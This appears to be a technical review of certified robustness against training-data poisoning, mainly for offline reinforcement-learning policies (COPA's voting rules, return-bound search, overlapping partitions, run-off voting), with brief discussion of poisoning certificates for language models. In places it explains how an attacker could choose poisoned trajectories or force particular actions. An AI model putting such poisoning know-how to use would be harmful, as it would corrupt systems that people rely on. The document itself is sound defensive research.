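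Using a window also does not raise the threshold when every subpolicy repeats its vote. In the Freeway example, 38 subpolicies voted for forward, 8 for wait and 4 for back, which gave PARL a threshold of 14. If every subpolicy votes the same way at four successive steps, the margin is four times as large, but each poisoned subpolicy can also do four times as much damage, so the threshold is still 14. For the same reason, the threshold is still capped at half the number of subpolicies. TPARL can improve on PARL only if the votes have changed within the window while the best action has not, which is a narrower condition than temporal continuity.

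TPARL's threshold is tight in the same restricted sense as PARL's. Wu and colleagues construct an attack with one more trajectory than the threshold allows. Each planted trajectory passes through every state in the window, takes the rival action at each one and earns an enormous reward. The proof uses the same constructed learning algorithm as PARL's. Assuming that a real neural network would behave like this algorithm is even more pessimistic here than for PARL, because one trajectory has to reverse the network's vote at several states instead of one.

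### When the attacker can also change the window

DPARL also lets the attacker influence which window is used. In the example with six subpolicies, all six also vote for a₁ at s₀. With W_max = 8, the eight-step window has the largest average margin, 36 / 8 = 4.5, so DPARL uses it and chooses a₁. If that window were fixed, the threshold would be 2, because two poisoned subpolicies could shrink the margin of 36 by at most 32.

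However, if an attacker makes π₀ and π₁ vote for a₂ at every step, a₁ still leads over eight steps, but by an average of only 0.5 votes. At s₇ alone, a₂ leads five votes to one, a margin of 4, so DPARL switches to the one-step window and chooses a₂. With only one poisoned subpolicy, the eight-step average would be 2.5 against a margin of 2 at s₇, and DPARL would keep the eight-step window. DPARL's threshold is therefore 1, which is better than PARL's 0 but worse than TPARL's 2.

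DPARL's certificate must cover both kinds of attack. The calculation starts with TPARL's threshold for the window in use. Then, for every other window length and every rival action, it finds a number of poisoned subpolicies too small to make DPARL switch to that window and choose that action. The certified threshold is the smallest of all these numbers. Checking every window and every pair of actions takes more computation than TPARL's certificate, though not much more when a game has only three or four actions.

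This certificate is sound but not tight, because it simplifies the calculation by measuring the new window's margin against the action that was the strongest competitor before the attack. Another action may be a stronger competitor after the attack, making the real margin smaller and the attacker's task harder than calculated. Wu and colleagues leave a tighter per-state certificate for DPARL to future work.

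### Certificates that depend on the route

With either window rule, the certificate applies to a sequence of states. PARL's threshold at the kerb with a car near holds however the robot got there, but TPARL's holds only if the robot also passed through the same W − 1 states beforehand. If an attack changes an earlier action, the robot could reach the same kerb by another route. The window would then contain different votes, and the trainer would have to calculate a new threshold.

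In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) describe a similar problem for language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They too partition the training data, and the resulting models vote on each token. The usual certificate for a token assumes that the tokens before it are unchanged. If an attacker can change any of them, the certificate is unsound, because the models would be voting on how to continue a different text.

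This dependence on earlier states weakens the case for using windows at particular dangerous moments, such as braking for a pedestrian. A trainer can calculate PARL's threshold for a photographed street scene, and it applies whenever the car meets that exact scene. With TPARL or DPARL, the trainer would need a threshold for every sequence of states that could lead to that scene.

### Thresholds in the three environments

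Wu and colleagues tested both rules the same way they tested PARL, on the same subpolicies, with a window of 4 for TPARL and a maximum window of 5 for DPARL. They report two measures.

The *stability ratio* for a poisoning size K is the share of steps whose threshold is at least K:

stability ratio(K) = (number of steps with K̄ₜ ≥ K) / H.

The other measure is the average threshold over the episode, which equals the sum of the stability ratios for K = 1, 2, 3 and so on. An average of 2 can mean that every step has a threshold of 2, or that 8 per cent of the steps have a threshold of 25 and the rest have a threshold of 0. Windows are meant to help at the weakest steps, so the average is a rather crude measure of how well they work.

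With 50 subpolicies, the average thresholds were:

| Environment | Algorithm | PARL | TPARL (W = 4) | DPARL (W_max = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | DQN | 16.78 | 17.16 | 16.88 |
| Freeway | QR-DQN | 16.79 | 17.31 | 17.03 |
| Freeway | C51 | 16.82 | 17.08 | 17.61 |
| Breakout | DQN | 2.07 | 1.92 | 1.55 |
| Breakout | QR-DQN | 2.12 | 1.93 | 1.71 |
| Breakout | C51 | 2.43 | 2.37 | 1.90 |
| Highway | DQN | 7.16 | 6.27 | 6.32 |
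| Highway | QR-DQN | 6.52 | 5.02 | 4.61 |
| Highway | C51 | 7.95 | 6.55 | 6.69 |

Both window rules raised the average on Freeway with all three algorithms, with either 30 or 50 subpolicies, but the gains are small. The largest gain with 50 subpolicies is 0.79 of a trajectory, less than 5 per cent, and the smallest is well within the variation between runs. Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that temporal aggregation can "significantly improve the certifications", which is a generous description of these averages. The stability ratios show the same ordering, with the window rules ahead on Freeway and PARL often ahead in the other two environments.

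On Highway, windows lowered the average threshold by 12 to 29 per cent. On Breakout, TPARL was slightly worse than PARL, except with 30 subpolicies, where it did better for DQN (1.28 against 1.08) and C51 (1.42 against 1.10). DPARL was about a fifth to a quarter worse than PARL, and did worse than TPARL in every setting. Some of DPARL's shortfall against TPARL may be real vulnerability and some may be looseness in DPARL's certificate, but the two cannot be separated using the averages.

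The columns also compare the rules on different states. Each rule controls its own episode, so a rule that performs badly will visit states the others never reach, and its average includes the thresholds at those states. Running all three rules on the same recorded episodes would have shown more directly what the windows contribute.

The choice of algorithm mattered less than Wu and colleagues suggest. They conclude that QR-DQN and C51 consistently give more stable actions than DQN, but on Highway QR-DQN had lower averages than DQN in five of the six comparisons. C51 had higher averages than DQN in all six, which covered every rule with both 30 and 50 subpolicies.

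### Why windows rarely help

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between the environments to temporal continuity. Forward is nearly always the right action in Freeway, so votes from earlier steps usually still apply, whereas Breakout and Highway require frequent changes of action. Freeway also has few bottleneck states, which limits how much a window can gain.

In Highway, PARL with 50 subpolicies changed its action from one step to the next at 56 to 60 per cent of steps, depending on the algorithm, compared with 38 to 40 per cent for DPARL and 26 to 28 per cent for TPARL. Over a 30-step episode, that is about 17 changes for PARL and 8 for TPARL. Without any attack, PARL earned the highest return of the three and TPARL the lowest.

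TPARL's figure is low largely because its successive four-step windows share three states. PARL's figure is more informative because PARL can repeat an action whenever the subpolicies favour it. PARL drives well while changing its action at more than half of all steps, which is strong evidence that good actions do not persist in Highway. *Simultaneously Updating All Persistence Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly notes that deliberately repeating actions reduces the opportunities for control, and that doing so blindly can be dangerous in some environments.

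The explanation is less certain for Breakout, because Wu and colleagues describe the game but do not report how often the actions change. *Learning to Repeat* (2017) trained agents that choose both an action and how many times to repeat it. They averaged 14.6 repetitions in Freeway and 10.1 in Breakout. Freeway has the higher average, as expected, but if an agent can play Breakout while holding each action for ten steps, a four-step window should not do much harm. The comparison is only rough, because an agent that commits to repetitions in advance may play differently, and the two papers may not count steps in the same way.

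DPARL was supposed to avoid the problem by shortening its window where actions change quickly, but it did so only slightly. With 50 subpolicies, the average window was 2.7 to 2.8 steps in Freeway, 2.3 to 2.4 in Breakout and about 2.2 in Highway, where a window of 1 would often have been best. DPARL selects the window in which the subpolicies agree most, and they may have agreed strongly a few steps ago on an action that is now wrong.

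Liu and colleagues call the three rules "effectively interchangeable" for per-state stability and compare their own method only with PARL. Their description is about right for Freeway but not for Highway, which they do not use. Comparing only with PARL is still fair to COPA, since PARL is close to the best of the three rules in Freeway and usually the best elsewhere.

Their new runs of PARL also show how much the thresholds depend on the log. With 50 subpolicies trained on much smaller logs than Wu and colleagues used, the average threshold was about 10 on Freeway, down from almost 17, and about 6.5 on Breakout, roughly three times the earlier figure. Freeway was still the more stable game, but its threshold was less than twice Breakout's, compared with about eight times before. Wu and colleagues interpret the differences between environments as a sign of the environments' intrinsic robustness,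 but a gap that changes this much with the training data is hard to attribute to the games alone.

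## From stable actions to a guaranteed minimum return

The thresholds along a clean episode do not bound the return if an attack exceeds even one of them, because a single changed action can lead to states for which nobody has calculated a threshold, as the delivery robot's collision showed.

Wu and colleagues bound the return with an algorithm called COPA-SEARCH, which explores every episode that could result when an attack of size K changes the policy's actions, and takes the lowest return among them. They assume a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, so the same sequence of actions always leads to the same states and rewards. The idea of searching over episodes comes from earlier work by four of the same researchers on attackers who disturb what a trained policy observes.

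### Searching every reachable episode

At each state, the search needs a *possible action set*, which contains every action that an attack of size K could make the policy choose. If the set has one action, the search follows it. If it has several, the search branches, forming a tree of possible episodes.

For example, a delivery robot makes two decisions on a short round. It first chooses between the main road and a side street, then either waits for a gap in the traffic or goes at once. The clean policy takes the main road and waits.

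| Route | Return | Smallest K that allows the first action | Smallest K that allows the second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, wait | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Main road, go | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Side street, wait | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Side street, go | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The search goes through these routes in order of K:

1. It runs the clean policy, which earns 20. At both states on the way, it calculates the smallest K that would allow another action, and puts that action in a *priority queue*, a list sorted by K. The queue now holds "go" on the main road (K = 4) and the side street (K = 12).
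2. It takes the first entry from the queue. Nothing changes below K = 4, so the return lower bound is 20 for K up to 3. At K = 4 the robot may go at once on the main road, and the bound falls to 12.
3. The next entry is the side street, at K = 12. This leads to a new state, where both actions are possible for an attack of that size. The search follows both and finds returns of 15 and 3, so the bound falls to 3.
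4. It continues until the queue is empty or K reaches a limit set by the user. If the user stops it early, the bounds for the values of K it has finished remain valid.

The vote in the side street is so close that one poisoned trajectory could change it. This doesn't affect the bound for K < 12, because no attack that small can bring the robot there.

When rewards are never negative, the search can save time by *pruning*, which means abandoning a route as soon as its rewards so far reach the lowest return already found, since its return cannot end lower. This works for Freeway and Breakout. Pruning would be a mistake with a reward of −100 for collisions, because a route with a high running total could still end in a collision and a lower return.

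For implementing the search, Wu and colleagues' description is more reliable than their pseudocode. The pseudocode stores the minimum for each K just before exploring the routes that become possible at that K, so the stored value is valid only for smaller attacks.

If two actions were possible at every step, the tree would have about a billion routes for an episode of 30 steps and about 4 × 10²² for one of 75. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of states can grow exponentially with the dimension of the state, and suspect that a guarantee with no assumptions about the environment may have to cover them all. In practice, the search is manageable only while K is below the threshold at most states, which leaves only one possible action at each of them.

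The search must also try bad actions to see what happens next. That requires an exact simulator, or an environment that the trainer can safely restart and replay as often as needed. People often choose offline learning because they have neither. A hospital, for example, cannot give patients the wrong treatment to find out how far a return might fall. PARL's thresholds avoid this problem because calculating them only requires counting votes.

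### Which actions an attack can produce

A possible action set that is too large still gives a valid bound, but it adds routes that no attack can produce. These extra routes slow the search and may lower the bound unnecessarily. Wu and colleagues therefore work out the exact set for PARL.

An attack of size K changes at most K votes. To make action a win, the attacker does best to turn all of them into votes for a, which gives it n_a + K. Any other action a′ must then finish with at most that many votes, or one fewer if it wins ties against a. If a′ has too many, the attacker has to take the excess from it. All of this must come out of the same K votes, so the possible action set is

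A(K) = { a : Σ over a′ ≠ a of max( n_a′ − n_a − K + 1[a′ < a], 0 ) ≤ K }.

A simpler test compares action a only with the current winner. Changing one vote can narrow the gap between them by two, so a passes if it trails by at most 2K votes, or 2K − 1 if ties go to the current winner.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with votes of 10, 9 and 1 for a₁, a₂ and a₃, where the lower-numbered action wins ties. For K = 5, the simple test admits a₃, which trails a₁ by exactly nine votes. Moving five votes from a₁ to a₃ would put a₃ ahead of a₁ by 6 to 5, but a₂ would still have 9 and would win. For a₃ to win with 6 votes, a₁ and a₂ would both have to fall to 5, losing nine votes between them, but the attacker can change only five. The exact set is therefore {a₁, a₂}, and a₃ does not enter it until K = 7.

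The two tests differ only when several actions are well ahead of the one being tested. In the earlier Freeway vote of 38 for forward, 8 for wait and 4 for back, both tests admit wait at K = 15 and back at K = 18.

The Freeway vote also shows that these sets are useful apart from the search. The tolerable poisoning threshold is 14, but the player is guaranteed not to move back under attacks up to size 17. Ghitu and Wicker later made the same kind of calculation for language models, finding the smallest attack that could make the ensemble produce a particular harmful token. They describe theirs as the first algorithm to certify against such targeted attacks, although PARL's action set already provided the equivalent certificate for policies.

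### Harder sets for the window rules

For TPARL, which adds up votes over a fixed window of steps, Wu and colleagues use a set of actions that may be too large. It includes action a if, for every rival, poisoning some K subpolicies would put a ahead of that rival, even if those subpolicies differ from rival to rival.

An example with two subpolicies and a window of two steps shows this. The first subpolicy votes for a₁ at both steps, the second votes for a₂ at both, and a₃ gets no votes and loses ties. Poisoning the first subpolicy puts a₃ ahead of a₁, and poisoning the second puts it ahead of a₂, so the set for K = 1 contains a₃. But a₃ never wins, because poisoning either subpolicy gives it only two votes, which ties it with the action the other subpolicy votes for.

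Finding the exact set requires checking whether a single group of K subpolicies can beat all the rivals at once. Wu and colleagues prove that this is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large class of problems for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. They prove this by showing that a method for finding the exact set would also solve *set cover*, a standard problem of this kind. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether K sets from a given list together contain every item in a given collection.

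The proof turns each item into an action and each set into a subpolicy that votes at least once for every item in it. Additional subpolicies bring the total for each item to exactly K × W votes, where W is the length of the window. The target action starts with no votes and loses ties. Poisoning K subpolicies can give the target at most K × W votes, so it wins only if every item loses at least one vote. The attacker must therefore find K subpolicies that between them voted for every item, which is the set cover problem. Poisoning an additional subpolicy doesn't help, because each one votes for only one item, and the attacker could instead poison a subpolicy whose set contains that item.

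Wu and colleagues take this result as a sign of TPARL's robustness, since an attacker who wants to force a particular action faces an NP-complete problem. This gives little protection in the games they study, because the proof needs many actions and very long windows, while Freeway has three actions and their window has four steps. With only two competing actions, a short program could quickly find the exact set by tracking which vote reductions are achievable with each number of subpolicies. An attacker could run this program, and the trainer could also use it to get a better bound.

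DPARL chooses its window at each step, so an attacker may be able to change the window as well as the votes. Wu and colleagues therefore combine the current action, the actions an attack could produce in the current window, and the actions it could produce by switching to another window. The resulting set includes every action an attack could produce, but it may also include some that no attack could. No one yet knows whether the exact set can be computed in polynomial time.

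### The same attack has to work at every step

Wu and colleagues describe their return certification as tight, and they prove that, for PARL, each action in the possible action set can be produced by some attack. That proof covers one state at a time, but an episode contains many states, and the attacker must choose which subpolicies to poison before it begins. COPA-SEARCH does not enforce this restriction, so it in effect lets the attacker poison a different group of K subpolicies at every step.

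In a small example worked out from COPA's definitions, three subpolicies control a robot at the kerb. Going at s₁ takes the robot to s₂, going again takes it to s₃, and going a third time causes a collision, which gives a return of 0. Every other route has a return of 10.

| State | Vote of π₁ | Vote of π₂ | Vote of π₃ | Poisoning that changes the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | go | wait | wait | π₂ or π₃ |
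| s₂ | wait | go | wait | π₁ or π₃ |
| s₃ | wait | wait | go | π₁ or π₂ |

For K = 1, "go" is in the possible action set at all three states. The search therefore includes the path that ends in the collision and reports a bound of 0. But no single poisoned subpolicy can cause this collision. For example, poisoning π₁ cannot change the action at s₁, because π₁ already votes "go" there and the other two subpolicies outvote it. The return is 10 under every attack of size 1, and reducing it to 0 takes an attack of size 2.

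The gap can be larger with more subpolicies. Replacing each of the three subpolicies with 16 identical copies makes every vote 32 to 16. When waiting wins ties, the search allows the collision from K = 9, but an attacker must poison at least 14 subpolicies to win all three votes. Longer episodes can also widen the gap. Suppose there are five subpolicies and a harmful route passes through ten states, with a different set of three subpolicies voting against the harmful action in each state. The search allows the route at K = 1, but a real attack needs K = 3.

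The search assumes that forcing a route takes only as much poisoning as forcing its hardest step. The true amount lies somewhere between that and the sum over all the steps. If the same subpolicies are easy to outvote at every state, the search's figure may equal the true amount. Neighbouring states in a game look alike, so these subpolicies probably overlap a good deal, but Wu and colleagues report only how many subpolicies disagree, not which ones, so the size of the gap in their experiments is unknown.

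The search also inherits the assumption that one poisoned trajectory gives the attacker full control of a subpolicy. For a per-state threshold, this means control of one vote, but for a return bound, the attacker may need to use that one trajectory to dictate different votes at dozens or hundreds of states. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call for certificates that use knowledge of how ordinary, finite-width networks respond to poisoning. Such certificates would probably improve return bounds more than they would improve per-state thresholds, though nobody has developed them for policies like these.

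### Collective certificates

Researchers working on classifiers have already dealt with a single attack that must succeed many times. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who wants to change as many predictions on a test set as possible. Certifying each prediction separately and counting those that might change gives a valid upper bound on the number of changes, but it allows for the attacker poisoning different classifiers for different test inputs. A *collective certificate* assumes that the same classifiers are poisoned for the whole test set.

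For a partitioned ensemble, the calculation has one variable x_g for each classifier g, equal to 1 if the attacker poisons it and 0 otherwise. The variables can add up to at most K. At each test input, the original winner c and a rival c′ then have

- n_c − (the number of poisoned classifiers that voted for c) votes for c, and
- n_c′ + (the number of poisoned classifiers that did not vote for c′) votes for c′.

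The prediction counts as changed if any rival overtakes c or ties with it and wins the tie-break. A solver looks for the choice of x_g that changes the most predictions. The remaining predictions are certified, although the certificate doesn't identify which ones they are. Chen and colleagues prove that the answer is exact if the attacker fully controls every poisoned classifier. In the kerb example with K = 1, this method shows that at most two of the three votes can change outcome, whereas separate certificates would allow all three to change.

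They compared the two methods on test sets of 10,000 inputs. Bank contains records of telemarketing calls, and Electricity contains data on electricity prices.

| Dataset | Classifiers | K | Predictions that may change, certified separately | Predictions that may change, certified collectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 20 | 1 | 401 | 282 |
| Bank | 20 | 5 | 5,314 | 5,070 |
| Electricity | 20 | 1 | 142 | 85 |
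| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 2,732 | 2,146 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 4,680 | 4,088 |

For K = 1, separate certificates considerably overstated the possible damage. The relative overstatement shrank as K grew, and on Bank it fell from 30 to 5 per cent of the separately certified figure. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rapidly growing number of combinations the attacker can choose from, one of which is likely to change most of the vulnerable predictions. A harmful route through an episode may behave differently, because the attacker has to win every vote along it rather than just most of them.

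Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so Chen and colleagues also split the test set into small groups, solve each group separately and add up the results. This gives a looser bound in principle, because the attacker can choose again for each group. But on CIFAR-10 it gave better certificates, because the solver ran out of time on the full test set. With 50 classifiers and K = 10, the upper bound on the number of changes was 4,088 using groups and 4,565 using the full test set.

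Ghitu and Wicker have adapted this method to language models. They certify a batch of 100 prompts together, reasoning that an attacker who wants to control a whole conversation must succeed at every turn. For Gemma2-2B, with 20 partitions and K = 5, certifying the prompts together raised the share with a certified first token from 45 to 54 per cent. But the prompts form a fixed list, so changing one answer does not change the next prompt, whereas changing an action in an episode can change the states that follow.

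Nobody appears to have applied collective certificates to trajectories that branch in this way, but doing so would be fairly straightforward. Whenever COPA-SEARCH extends a PARL route, it could check whether a single group of K subpolicies can produce all the actions on the route so far. This is again a problem with one yes-or-no variable per subpolicy. If no such group exists, the search can discard the route and everything beyond it. In the kerb example, the check would raise the bound for K = 1 from 0 to 10. Each check takes time, but discarding impossible routes early could make the tree much smaller.

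### Bounds in the three environments

Wu and colleagues ran the search for 400 steps in Freeway, 75 in Breakout and the full 30 in Highway. Complete Atari episodes can last tens of thousands of steps. Wu and colleagues say they stopped early partly to limit computation, and that short episodes of equal length are enough to compare the algorithms and voting rules.

The bound for K = 0 is the return without poisoning. For PARL with 50 DQN subpolicies, it was 4 in Freeway, 2 in Breakout and 28.31 in Highway. The Atari returns are so small that the bounds are very coarse. In Freeway, losing one of the four crossings lowers the bound by a quarter. In Breakout, the same policy averaged about 60 over 1,000 steps, so a guarantee covering the first 75 steps and a return of 2 leaves out nearly all of the game.

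As K grows, the bound stays at its initial value until an attack can lower the return by changing an action on the clean episode. It then falls in steps as more trajectories become possible. Wu and colleagues plot these declines but don't tabulate the values. Freeway tolerated larger attacks than the other two environments, as its higher thresholds would suggest, and 50 subpolicies gave higher bounds than 30. QR-DQN and C51 almost always had higher bounds than DQN. In Highway, C51 had the highest bounds for large K, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its larger share of states with high thresholds. The policies ranked similarly at other episode lengths.

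Liu and colleagues report that COPA could guarantee at least half of the original return with up to 0.008 per cent of the training data poisoned. In Freeway, this would be about ten trajectories.

TPARL and DPARL consistently gave higher bounds than PARL in Freeway, but not in Breakout or Highway. The Freeway result is stronger evidence for windows than the small differences in average thresholds, because PARL gave lower bounds there despite having the advantage of exact action sets. DPARL was sometimes worse than TPARL. Wu and colleagues suggest that attackers may be able to exploit DPARL's changing window, or that its action sets may be too large.

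All of these bounds apply to one starting state and one fixed version of the environment. The search requires the environment's randomness to be held constant, whereas Wu and colleagues varied it across the 20 runs they averaged in the per-state experiments. Liu and colleagues object that COPA therefore certifies specific, repeatable trajectories rather than the policy's overall performance. They use differential privacy to bound the expected return instead.

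### Environments with randomness

Wu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a way to extend the search to random environments. At each state, the trainer would take the same action many times and record the resulting states. The search would then branch over these states as well as the possible actions, and its bound would hold with high probability instead of certainty.

This makes an already large tree larger, and if the recorded states miss the real next state even once in a thousand steps, about a third of 400-step episodes will leave the tree at some point. Taking the minimum over all branches also treats random outcomes as if the attacker had chosen them. Even for K = 0, the bound would be the return in the unluckiest recorded episode, which could be far below the policy's average. A search that averaged over the random outcomes and took the minimum only over the attacker's choices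 would come closer to the expected return, but the trainer would have to estimate each outcome's probability and also allow for error in those estimates.

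## What the certificates cost, and how far better voting can cut the cost

Splitting the log into more partitions increases the maximum possible thresholds but leaves each subpolicy with less data. Subpolicies that learn too little disagree more, as the CIFAR-10 classifiers did, and earn lower returns even when nobody has tampered with the log. Each subpolicy also takes time to train and run. Differentially private training instead adds noise that directly worsens the policy.

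### Clean performance

Wu and colleagues compared COPA with a single DQN policy trained on the whole log. With 50 subpolicies, the average returns over 20 episodes, with their standard deviations, were:

| Environment | Single policy | PARL | TPARL (W = 4) | DPARL (W_max = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.00 ± 0.89 | 10.95 ± 0.97 | 11.65 ± 0.65 | 11.90 ± 0.89 |
| Breakout | 97.60 ± 117.28 | 60.25 ± 31.99 | 14.95 ± 7.24 | 45.00 ± 13.44 |
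| Highway | 28.90 ± 0.87 | 29.05 ± 0.62 | 13.43 ± 8.29 | 22.51 ± 8.01 |

PARL lost nothing in Highway and about one crossing in twelve in Freeway. The Freeway loss is small but probably real, since the difference of 1.05 is more than three times its standard error, although Wu and colleagues call the results comparable.

Breakout is harder to judge. The single policy's standard deviation is larger than its average of 97.6. Scores cannot fall below zero, so this suggests that a few very good episodes account for much of the average. PARL scores 37 points lower, but the standard error of that gap is about 27, so these runs are too noisy to show whether PARL loses most of the return or none of it. TPARL clearly does lose return, since it scores 45 points below PARL with a standard error of about 7. Its spread of 7 around an average of 15 mostly reflects consistently poor play, although Wu and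 colleagues count the smaller spread of their policies as a gain in stability.

The standard deviations also leave out variation between training runs. They describe 20 episodes played by the same trained policies, and a second training run might have given different averages. This matters a good deal in Breakout, because the returns of the single policy and the subpolicies were still fluctuating widely at the end of training.

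Longer windows lowered the return in Breakout, from 60 with no window to 38 with two steps, 26 with three and 15 with four, as outdated votes outweighed current ones. In Highway, a two-step window cut the return from 29 to 17. But in Freeway, every window did better than PARL, and the three-step window averaged 12.40, slightly more than the single policy.

The number of partitions made much less difference. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of DQN subpolicies from 30 to 50, PARL's return rose slightly in all three environments. Their logs were evidently large enough for 50 partitions, and possibly for many more.

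### Training and running 50 policies

Each Atari policy trained for 50 epochs of 1 million randomly drawn samples, regardless of its partition's size. A single policy therefore processed 50 million samples, and an ensemble of 50 processed 2.5 billion. The subpolicies can train in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

Even with this budget, a few of the Freeway subpolicies failed to learn. Most of the others learned more slowly than the single policy but ended at a similar return. PARL's average threshold of almost 17 in Freeway corresponds to a vote of roughly 42 to 8, and some of those eight votes may come from the failed subpolicies, which are still counted.

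Running the policy is also slower. An episode of up to 1,000 steps in Freeway took 2.5 seconds with the single policy and 79 seconds with DPARL and 50 subpolicies. In Breakout the times were 2 and 108 seconds. DPARL therefore takes about a tenth of a second per decision, which would be too slow for some robots. PARL should be faster because its certificate is simpler, but Wu and colleagues do not report its running time.

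Work on image classifiers suggests a way to reduce the computation needed for both training and classification. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that a network with less to learn from can be smaller. They divided the width of each layer by the square root of the number of partitions. Computation grows roughly with the square of the width, so the narrow networks together should need about as much computation as one wide network. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk here to 64 × 64 pixels, 16 narrow networks trained in 2.9 hours, against 5.3 hours for one wide network. Classifying 50,000 images still took the narrow networks 78 seconds, against 14 for the wide one, because some parts of a network shrink only in proportion to its width.

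COPA's proof still holds if the subpolicies use narrower networks or fewer training samples. But the networks used for Atari games are already small, so the savings would probably be more modest.

### The certified share of the log

If each of u partitions holds n trajectories, the log holds N = u × n, and the ceiling of u/2 amounts to

(u/2) / N = 1 / (2n)

of the log. The certified share can therefore never exceed a limit set by the size of the partitions. The table compares COPA's logs with the smaller ones that Liu and colleagues used when they ran PARL again, all with 50 subpolicies.

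| Log | Trajectories | Per partition | Ceiling of 25, as a share | PARL's average threshold, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, 2022 | 121,892 | 2,438 | 0.02% | 0.014% |
| Breakout, 2022 | 209,049 | 4,181 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Freeway, 2025 | 976 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Breakout, 2025 | 3,648 | 73 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The certificates in the first two rows are tiny compared with known attacks. Zhou and colleagues attacked 1 per cent of the data and Gong and colleagues 10 per cent, which are 50 and 500 times the largest share that COPA could certify in Freeway. Wu and colleagues reply that certificates for classifiers are also small, citing one of 20 images, or 0.05 per cent, on the traffic sign dataset GTSRB, and suggest that the problem may be intrinsically hard. But the same formula explains most of that figure, because GTSRB's partitions held about 780 images each, which limited the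 certificate to 0.06 per cent.

With only 20 trajectories per partition, the subpolicies in the 2025 Freeway runs still agreed often enough to certify about 1 per cent of the log on average. This suggests COPA's partitions were much larger than a stable vote requires. To be useful, though, a partition must still be large enough for a subpolicy to learn to play well.

### Overlapping training sets

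Several groups have tried to get stronger certificates for classifiers from the same amount of data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, let the training sets overlap:

1. Hash every sample into one of u × d small parts.
2. Copy each part into d of u × d training sets, following a fixed rule that does not depend on the data.
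3. Train a classifier on each training set and take a vote.

Each classifier still learns from 1/u of the data, and a poisoned sample still reaches 1/u of the classifiers. The advantage is that the classifiers it reaches are unlikely to all be voting for the winner.

Suppose four classifiers vote three to one for "forward" over "wait", and "wait" wins ties. With disjoint partitions, one poisoned sample can make the vote two to two, so the threshold is 0. With d = 4 there are 16 classifiers, and the same proportions give a vote of 12 to 4. If every part reaches three classifiers that vote "forward" and one that already votes "wait", a poisoned sample can switch only three votes. "Forward" then still wins 9 to 7, so the threshold is 1.

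The certificate has the same form as TPARL's, with the d classifiers that use a part in place of the W time steps of a window. If xⱼ of the classifiers that use part j vote for the winner and yⱼ vote for a rival, poisoning that part can shrink the winner's lead by at most

hⱼ = d + xⱼ − yⱼ.

As before, the K largest of these values must add up to no more than the lead, after the tie-break. Gosch and colleagues also allow for copied data in their general theorem, but their condition depends only on how many classifiers a sample reaches. Copying doesn't help under that condition, because the lead and the damage both grow by a factor of d. The gain comes from checking the votes of the specific classifiers each sample reaches.

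For very large d, the best case is that every part reaches a typical mix of voters. If m is the winner's lead as a fraction of all votes, each poisoned sample then reduces that lead by (1 + m)/u of the vote instead of 2/u, so the threshold rises from about um/2 to about um/(1 + m). In the Freeway vote of 38, 8 and 4, m is 0.6 and the threshold could rise from 14 to 18. The threshold could almost double in a close vote but would not change in a unanimous one.

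The measured gains are smaller. On CIFAR-10 with u = 50, Wang and colleagues raised the share of images that were correctly classified and certified against 10 changes from 46.4 to 50.3 per cent. About 38 per cent of the images gained a larger certificate, usually by one change. Accuracy without an attack stayed the same. These gains required d = 32, which meant training 1,600 classifiers instead of 50.

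The proof holds unchanged if trajectories replace images. But with COPA's training budget, 1,600 DQN subpolicies would process 80 billion samples in total, and all 1,600 would have to vote at every step. The return bound would also be harder to compute exactly, because finding the exact possible action set would be the same kind of problem as it is for TPARL.

### A second round of voting

Another improvement needs less computation and uses votes that a simple majority wastes. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method in which every classifier first votes as usual. Each classifier then votes again in a run-off, for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher, so classifiers that first voted for a third class also help decide the result.

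Suppose 50 subpolicies control a paddle. 22 vote for left, 16 for right and 12 for staying put, and left wins ties. Under PARL, left's lead of 6 gives a threshold of 3. If 10 of the 12 subpolicies that voted to stay put rank left above right, left wins a run-off against right by 32 to 18, and an attacker needs to change 8 votes to reverse the result.

The certificate must also cover attacks on the first round. The attacker can eliminate left by moving six of its votes, one to right and five to staying put, which leaves 16 for left and 17 for each of the others. The attacker could also replace right with staying put in the run-off and make staying put beat left. If left would win that run-off by 32 to 18 as well, this again takes at least eight changes. The smallest of these attacks changes six votes, so the threshold is 5.

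The run-off raised the share of certified images for ordinary disjoint partitions by up to 4.7 percentage points on MNIST and just over 3 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with no extra training. The largest gains were against large attacks, and accuracy without an attack fell slightly. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, the run-off beat overlapping training sets with d = 32 against attacks of 15 or more images, with a thirty-second of the training. In another CIFAR-10 comparison, with 250 partitions and d = 16, Rezaei and colleagues needed about 3 hours on one graphics card to train the disjoint classifiers and 47 hours for the overlapping ones.

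The reported gain of 27.7 points needs more caution. It comes from a variant that trains 32 networks on each partition and averages their scores. On CIFAR-10, this certified 47.6 per cent of images against 20 changes, compared with 27.5 per cent with 16 networks. Going from 16 to 32 networks made less than half a point of difference on GTSRB. Nothing in the method explains the jump on CIFAR-10, so the gains of 3 to 5 points are a safer guide.

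The run-off suits DQN well because a DQN subpolicy already estimates the return of every action, so its estimates can be used to compare any two. How much the run-off would help depends on the number of actions. With two actions it changes nothing, and in the Freeway vote of 38, 8 and 4 it could raise the threshold from 14 to at most 16. Breakout has four actions and much closer votes, so there is more to gain. However, the run-off relies on estimates for actions that the subpolicy did not choose, and these may be poor for actions that are rare in its partition.

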